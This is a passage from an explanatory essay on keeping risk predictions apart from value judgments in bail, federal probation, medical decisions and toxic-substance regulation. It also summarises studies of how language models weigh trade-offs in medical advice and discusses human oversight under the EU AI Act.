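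A learned trade-off also includes values that nobody should copy. Laidlaw and Russell warn that systems that learn from human decisions could reproduce racism and sexism. They suggest estimating *c* separately for each group, for example to check whether a doctor uses a different threshold for patients without insurance. But the estimates don't show which differences are acceptable. A model trained on Virginia's sentences would probably learn both leniency towards young offenders and severity towards Black offenders, and a person would have to specify that only the leniency should be kept.

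### Answers that change between sittings

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems if they answer consistently. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and gave each of them 60 pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

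Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and in the second study people gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. The other three were meant to be controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours afterwards. People chose the first patient 63% of the time. Across both studies, people departed from their own usual answer to the controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. For the pair just described, they did so 14% of the time. By a rough calculation, a person's answers to that pair in two randomly chosen sittings would differ about one time in five.

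These were probably not slips, because participants in the second study had to confirm every choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them. Answers were less stable for pairs that people found difficult. Someone who considers two patients almost equally deserving may well choose differently on different days without having changed her values. This matters little for a survey that averages many answers, but more for a tool that learns one person's trade-off from a single session. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions. Asking several times would help, but it wouldn't show whether a person is wavering or has changed her mind.

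Recent events may also change people's trade-offs. This may be one reason the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became stricter for a while after hearing the case of someone accused of serious violence while on release. A committee that sets a threshold when no such case is recent, before it knows who will be harmed, avoids that influence, but it may also find the harm too easy to ignore.

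### Trade-offs in the advice of language models

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could work out payoffs. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, make that assumption harder to defend. A user can describe a case to one and get advice on what to do, without first getting a probability or applying a threshold. Any such advice involves a trade-off, which researchers have begun to measure.

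*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares how 12 language models and 25 US physicians responded to 50 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. But a typical model, asked about each case ten times, gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The models were about as consistent on cases that split the physicians as on the others.

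To find the values behind the choices, the researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They then estimated how much weight each model and each physician gave to these four values. Most models' weights fell within the range of the individual physicians' weights. The weights depend on debatable labels, since physicians who relabelled the options agreed only 59% of the time. Still, the models' choices favoured some values over others fairly consistently, which is enough for a decision rule.

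A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model in wide use would apply the same priorities to patients everywhere. This would bring the consistency that defenders of fixed rules want, but no legislature or guideline committee would have debated the rule. A model's priorities come partly from its training text and partly from the people developers hire to rate its answers. Yu and colleagues note that one influential early model, InstructGPT, relied on only about 40 contractors. Their ratings helped shape the model's priorities, but probably none of them meant to decide how to weigh a psychiatric patient's freedom against his safety.

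A model could still serve patients well if its recommendations reflected the values they stated. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether four families of models do this. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the average aggressiveness of the treatment they recommended shifted by between 0.5 and 1.1 on the study's scale. How much a patient's wishes affect the recommendation therefore depends on which model the hospital uses. Instructing the models to list the patient's values before reasoning about the case made their recommendations less responsive to those values, so a model that repeats a patient's wishes may not give them much weight.

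In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. The instructions explicitly stated how many times worse one error was than the other, up to 20 times in either direction. The threshold for high risk should be about 5% when a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and about 95% when the reverse is true, so the models' answers should change greatly.

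The researchers tried three wordings on each of four models, and only 2 of the 12 combinations responded correctly to both kinds of cost. More often, a higher stated cost shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it applied to. The models had the information they needed but didn't combine it reliably. The researchers could recover the patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as standard statistical methods predict it, and could also recover which error the instructions called worse. All four models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a hospital can't assume that a model will apply a threshold just because the prompt includes one.

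Governments are considering similar tools for legal decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time needed to rule on a claim for unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A program would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign or revise the decision, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. Some of these claims depend on value judgments, such as whether a worker had good enough reason to quit. The referee would formally make that judgment, but would have little time to form an independent view, and the prospect of an investigation could act like the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

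### Predicting someone's values and having authority to apply them

Even if a program could predict with certainty how a citizen will vote, election officials could not cast her vote for her, because it counts only if she casts it. Similarly, a surgeon must ask a patient who is awake for her consent, even if the surgeon is certain she would agree.

When a patient is unconscious and can't be asked what she wants, some bioethicists have proposed predicting it from the choices of similar people, or from what she has said and written. Accuracy matters a lot because the alternative is often a relative's guess. But the prediction is only evidence for whoever has the authority to decide. A husband who has promised his wife not to keep her on a ventilator may reasonably give that promise more weight than a prediction based on strangers' choices.

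A model might predict more accurately than any judge could how the public would weigh a month in jail against a burglary. That prediction would be useful to a legislature, but it would not be law. People who have authority over a decision can sometimes delegate it. A patient may tell her clinic to use whatever threshold her past answers imply, and she can withdraw the instruction at any time. A judge who told a program to apply the threshold implied by her own past decisions would be delegating a power she holds on the public's behalf. She would need the public's permission, and the defendant would need someone to appeal to when the program got his case wrong.

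## Procedures that keep prediction and value judgment apart

Even when everyone accepts who may set a trade-off, people often argue about facts and values together without noticing. This happened in Denver in 1974, when the police department wanted new handgun ammunition. The police said that their round-nosed bullet too often failed to stop a person from shooting back, and the chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were nothing but outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published the case in *Science* in 1976, separated the questions of fact in the dispute from the questions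 of value.

The two sides had been arguing about particular bullets, so politicians were judging ballistics, which they did poorly, and ballistics experts were making policy judgments. Hammond and Adelman first learned from the policymakers that three things mattered to them in a bullet: the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these. A formula multiplied each rating by a weight and added up the results. The policymakers were supposed to set the weights but could not agree on any, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally.

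The bullet chosen with the formula was better at stopping people than the one the police were using, and less likely to cause serious injury or harm bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point the chief had wanted. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

The agreement seems to have come mostly from the experts' ratings. Stopping power depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while injury and danger to bystanders depended largely on how far the bullet penetrated. People in the dispute had assumed that stopping power and injury always rose together, but a bullet could improve on the old one in all three respects. Anyone who cared about the three aims would prefer such a bullet, however they weighted the aims. People who disagree about values can therefore sometimes agree on a decision once the facts are clear, but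 only if such an option exists.

The weights did matter for choosing among the best bullets. Dawes notes that only eight were not inferior to some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of these. Equal weights gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight, because the ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated and each counted as much as stopping power. Suppose bullet A scores 80 out of 100 for stopping power and 40 for each kind of safety, while bullet B scores 50 and 60. With three equal weights, B wins by 57 to 53. If the two kinds of safety count as one, A wins by 60 to 55. Choosing between these weightings is a value judgment, and counting both kinds of safety may well be right, because a suspect and a bystander are different people.

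Dawes argues that the choice of weights often makes little difference. If two measures are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80. His argument requires that the measures not be negatively correlated. Among the eight best bullets, more stopping power had to come with more harm, so the weights did make a difference.

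Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) later called the aim "separating truth from justice" in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*. They complained that policymakers overlook the available methods for dealing with uncertainty in scientific judgments.

### Risk assessment and risk management

In 1983 the US National Research Council (NRC), which advises the federal government, proposed a similar division for the regulation of toxic substances. Its report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Assessors ask whether the substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in, then combine the answers to estimate the risk. Managers weigh that risk against the cost of regulation and any other factors the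 law requires them to consider. The NRC wanted agencies to keep the two tasks conceptually distinct, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate institution.

The report acknowledged that assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and that choosing among these involves policy. Suppose 10% of rats get tumours at a dose a thousand times higher than people take in. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, one person in 10,000 will get a tumour. If the substance is harmless below some dose, perhaps nobody will. The rat study cannot show which is right. The NRC recommended that agencies write guidelines on such assumptions, which makes it harder for an assessor to choose an assumption to suit the decision somebody wants.

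By 1996 the NRC was more worried about too little contact between the two sides than too much. *Understanding Risk* objects to treating the description of a risk as a summary that scientists write for decision-makers after the analysis. Scientists who work alone may accurately answer the wrong question, for example by estimating cancer deaths from a planned incinerator when its neighbours are worried about asthma. The report therefore recommends that analysis and deliberation inform each other throughout, and that the people affected help define the problem and interpret the results.

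The two reports are compatible if people can discuss what to estimate, and what the estimate means, without changing the estimate to suit their preferences. The Denver procedure worked roughly like this, since the policymakers named the dimensions before the experts rated anything. Similarly, for a pretrial tool, representatives of defendants and victims could help decide whether arriving an hour late counts as missing court, but they would have no say in the estimate of how often defendants miss court.

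### Tables of release conditions

A Release Conditions Matrix makes a committee's values public, much as Denver's weights did. The matrix usually has the PSA score for missing court along one side and the score for a new arrest along the other, and each cell lists the conditions of release, such as text reminders or regular meetings with an officer.

Anyone can work out from the table how the committee weighed the two risks. If it prescribes the same supervision for a defendant who scores 5 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest as for one who scores 3 on both, the committee has treated two steps in the risk of missing court as equal to one step in the risk of a new arrest. A defence lawyer can dispute that weighting without disputing either forecast. The table does less to separate prediction from value judgment at the hearing if the judge receives the scores and the recommendation together,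 as in Dane County.

### Coded overrides in federal probation

American federal probation officers must record why they depart from a score. They use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores 15 facts about a person's criminal record, work, drug use, social contacts and attitudes. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person in one of four levels, which determine how closely officers supervise him. A policy override of the level applies to officially listed groups: people convicted of sex offences, people with persistently violent behaviour or severe mental illness, and young people with long records. An officer can make a discretionary override for any other reason but must justify it in writing. A supervisor must approve both kinds.

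Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied the first assessments of 259,571 people. Officers had overridden 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards. The researchers checked how well the original and the changed levels predicted a new arrest within two years:

| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
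| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

In an earlier study of 58,524 assessments, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) found that low-risk people whom officers had moved to the top level were rearrested about as often as other low-risk people. Within a year, 4.2% of those moved up were rearrested, compared with 4.0% of those who stayed at low risk and 32% of people whom the tool itself put at the top.

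Closer supervision could in theory explain this, because officers may have spotted a real danger and then averted it. They averaged 3.1 contacts a month for the low-risk people they had moved to the top, compared with 1.1 for other low-risk people. In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the changed levels. But those two figures count the same arrests of the same people, so they would be equal whatever supervision had achieved. The 2016 study gives a better reason for doubt, because supervision would have had to offset the hidden danger almost exactly at each level to produce its rearrest rates. Among people who started at low/moderate risk, 10.8% of those moved to the top were rearrested, compared with 10.9% of those who stayed. Among people who started at moderate risk, both figures were 21.0%.

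But AUC is the wrong test for an override that expresses a value judgment. An officer may closely watch a man convicted of a sex offence because another such offence would be far worse than a drug arrest, not because he is especially likely to be arrested. Levels set for that reason will predict arrests badly, but this doesn't make them mistaken. Federal policy, however, describes an override as a correction to the risk estimate. The sex offence overrides were also partly provisional, since policy at the time recommended the top level while officers investigated how dangerous the person was. Officers now have to complete that investigation before they assign a level.

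The two federal codes therefore record whether a reason is on the official list, not whether it concerns risk or values. Officers did not apply that distinction reliably. In the 2016 study, Cohen and colleagues sorted the written justifications by topic and found that 45% of the "discretionary" overrides had reasons from the policy list. In the later study, more than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides involved things the PCRA already measures, most often a drug or alcohol problem. The officers may have thought the tool gave such problems too little weight, but the rearrest rates don't support that view. Other officers cited electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, which suggests that they raised the level because the case meant more work.

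Despite these findings, Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides. They warn that officers who lose the option might enter false facts to get the level they want. An honest override at least leaves a record that others can check.

### Asking patients what matters to them

Medicine has the most experience with asking people about their values before a decision. A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that describes the options, gives the probability of each result and helps the patient work out how much each result matters to her. Suppose a woman has a 6% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and a statin would prevent a quarter of these events. Of 1,000 women like her, 60 would have an event without the drug and 45 with it, so about 67 women would have to take a pill every day for ten years for one of them to avoid an event. A decision aid can present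 these figures and help her decide whether that chance of benefit is worth taking a daily pill.

In a Cochrane review of some 200 randomised trials, Dawn Stacey and colleagues found that decision aids improve patients' knowledge, give them more accurate expectations of benefit and harm, and make their choices more likely to fit the values they state. Most of the trials compare a whole decision aid with ordinary care, so they show that information and questions about values help when combined, but provide less evidence about what the questions add. The results also don't transfer easily to courts, because a patient chooses among risks to herself, while a judge weighs one person's freedom against another's safety.

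### Showing several thresholds at once

People who cannot name a threshold may still be able to choose between its consequences. A threshold display sets out the results of several cut-offs side by side. The 2016 federal data are sufficient to make one. If probation officers supervised only the riskiest people closely, and then moved the line down one level at a time, the results per 1,000 people without overrides would be as follows:

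| Levels under close supervision | People | Rearrested within a year | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 63 | 20 | 43 |
| Moderate and high | 256 | 61 | 195 |
| All but low | 663 | 105 | 558 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 118 | 882 |

Moving the line from high to moderate adds about four people who are not rearrested for each one who is. The next move adds about eight, and the last about 24. An official who would closely supervise at most five people needlessly to reach one who will be rearrested should stop at moderate, and can decide this without thinking about probabilities.

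Like any table of risk scores, the display doesn't show how many of these arrests closer supervision would prevent. The options on it can also influence the choice, since people often favour one in the middle. Researchers regularly compare tools using decision curves, which present similar information, but that doesn't show whether seeing a curve changes what a doctor or judge decides.

### Committing to a trade-off first

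A judge who sees a score of 14% can tell herself that her threshold was always about 12%. Asking her for the threshold before she sees the score makes this harder. The best evidence that this might work comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strengths the man had. When they committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

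These were laboratory experiments with imaginary applicants, and the participants were defending a stereotype rather than reacting to a score. But the mechanism is likely to be similar. People who already have a preference can adjust what they claim to value until it supports that preference, and they may do so sincerely.

### One bail hearing

These procedures can be combined, as in the following hypothetical hearing, which uses invented numbers. A man is charged with punching his neighbour, and his trial is 30 days away.

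1. **The ceiling.** Before seeing any score, the judge records the most severe restriction that the charge could justify. She decides that this charge could justify detention until trial. For shoplifting she might have written "supervision", and then no score could have put him in jail.
2. **The harms and the threshold.** He would lose his warehouse job, so she counts the 30 days as being as bad as 60 days in jail for somebody without one. She counts a serious assault as being as bad as 200 days, which is far more than the survey's median of a month. Detention is then justified only if he has more than a 60/200, or 30%, chance of committing a serious assault that jail would prevent.
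3. **The probability.** The clerk now shows her a form with no label and no recommendation. It gives a 6% chance of arrest for a violent offence within 30 days and lists the facts behind that figure.
4. **The decision.** She assumes that police make an arrest for only half of such offences and puts the risk at 12%. This is below her threshold, so she releases him and orders him to stay away from the neighbour.
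5. **The code.** If she decides otherwise, she records the reason as either "facts the tool lacks" or "a different trade-off".

The form recommends nothing, so a departure here means departing from her own threshold or from one that a legislature has set for her. Suppose the man sent the neighbour threatening messages that morning, and the neighbour shows them to her. She raises her estimate to 40% and detains the man. She chooses the first code, describes the messages and writes down the new estimate.

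Suppose instead that there are no threats, but she learns at this point that the neighbour has a heart condition and could die if the man hit him again. Her estimate stays at 12%, but she now considers an assault as bad as 1,000 days in jail. That lowers her threshold to 6%, so she detains him. The tool lacks this fact too, but the second code applies because the heart condition changes how bad the offence would be, not how likely it is. If she had known about it earlier, she should have included it in the second step. A judge who lowers her threshold after seeing the score, without naming any new harm, may be adjusting the threshold to fit what she wants to do.

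### Checking the reasons

An auditor can check the first code against what happens later. Suppose a judge releases 100 people scored at 35% risk because she knows facts that persuade her their true risk is 15%. Her facts were informative if about 15 of them offend, but added nothing to the score if about 35 do. The auditor needs many cases, because among only ten people with a true risk of 35%, two or fewer will offend about a quarter of the time. He can also check whether the tool had left out the facts she cited. Many of the federal officers' reasons would have failed that test.

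Decisions to detain are harder to check because the auditor has to compare the detained person with similar defendants whom other judges released. Federal probation is easier to audit because people under close supervision can still offend, though the supervision itself may change what they do.

Later events cannot confirm or refute the second code. If the judge detains a man because his neighbour is frail, nothing the man does afterwards can show whether she gave the neighbour's frailty the right weight. The auditor can instead check whether she is consistent, by collecting the cases in which the victim was frail and seeing whether she lowered her threshold in all of them or mainly when the defendant was Black. He also checks whether the law allows the reason. The law would not allow it in a city where judges may consider only the risk of missing court.

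If many judges keep giving the same lawful reason, such as a defendant's care for small children, the legislature or committee that sets the default threshold should probably take it into account. The codes would then gradually turn case-by-case judgments into a public rule that people can dispute.

### How the procedure can fail

A judge may decide first and choose the code afterwards. A judge who predicts badly has a particular incentive to choose the second code, because later arrests cannot prove it wrong. Requiring her to write down the new estimate or the new harm makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Kentucky's judges could satisfy the law with a reason as short as "flight risk", and the federal officers wrote long justifications that often repeated information already in the score.

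The numbers may also look more exact than they are. The judge in the example could hardly justify choosing 200 days over 180, but she could give a range. If a serious assault is as bad as somewhere between 150 and 300 days in jail, her threshold lies between 20% and 40%, and a man with a 12% risk is released either way. She needs to think harder only about defendants whose risk falls between those two percentages. Some people will still refuse to express an assault in days of jail, and the only good way to accommodate them within the procedure is the ceiling in its first step.

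Time is also an obstacle. In the large city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings lasted under five minutes. If the first two steps take two minutes per defendant and a court hears 60 defendants a day, they add two hours a day. A committee could save most of that time by setting a default ceiling and threshold for each type of charge, which the judge would change only for a stated reason. But the committee, rather than the judge, would then make most of the value judgments.

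The hardest problem may be finding anyone willing to put their name to a threshold. A judge who writes down 30% is saying she will release people with a 25% chance of committing a serious assault. If one of them kills somebody, her opponent at the next election will quote the form. She can protect herself by writing 5% every time, but the record would then be useless as evidence of what she believes. Legislators have the same incentive. Keeping the forms confidential would encourage honesty, but the public could not then see or dispute the threshold.

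Denver's policymakers avoided this problem because they could accept a better bullet without agreeing on weights. Courts should look for similar options before asking anyone to choose a threshold. If a text reminder or a ride to the courthouse gets a defendant to his hearing as reliably as jail would, nobody has to decide how many missed hearings are as bad as a month in a cell. Such options are probably rarer for serious violence.

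### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of many risk tools, but it doesn't require a procedure like this one. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

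These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 lets an official reject an output without saying whether she disputes the forecast or the trade-off. A company could comply by showing a recruiter a label such as "unsuitable" and a button to overrule it, provided that she understood the tool and could use the button freely. She might never learn what probability the label stood for or who chose the cut-off. The Act's requirement that people be able to interpret outputs correctly gives developers a reason to show the probability and who chose the cut-off, but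 does not clearly oblige them to.

### Combinations without a field trial

No well-known field trial has tested these parts together. In Dane County and Kentucky, nobody asked the judges for a threshold before they learned the defendant's score or risk level. Federal probation officers must record their reasons, but not the harms they are comparing, and nobody has randomly assigned this requirement to only some officers. Decision aids have been tested in many trials, but with patients who were choosing for themselves.

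No published trial appears to have tested a procedure in which working judges state a threshold, then see a probability without a label or recommendation, and then code any departure. None appears to have tested having auditors check the two codes separately, or having judges choose from a threshold display before real hearings. Some courts may have tried parts of this without publishing the results.

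A court could easily test whether seeing the score influences the threshold a judge sets. The form would ask for the threshold before showing the score in half of the cases, chosen by case number, and after showing it in the other half. A threshold written first cannot be a reaction to the score. If the thresholds a judge writes afterwards fall just below the score whenever she detains someone and just above it whenever she releases someone, while those she writes first do not, then she has been choosing her thresholds to fit her decisions.
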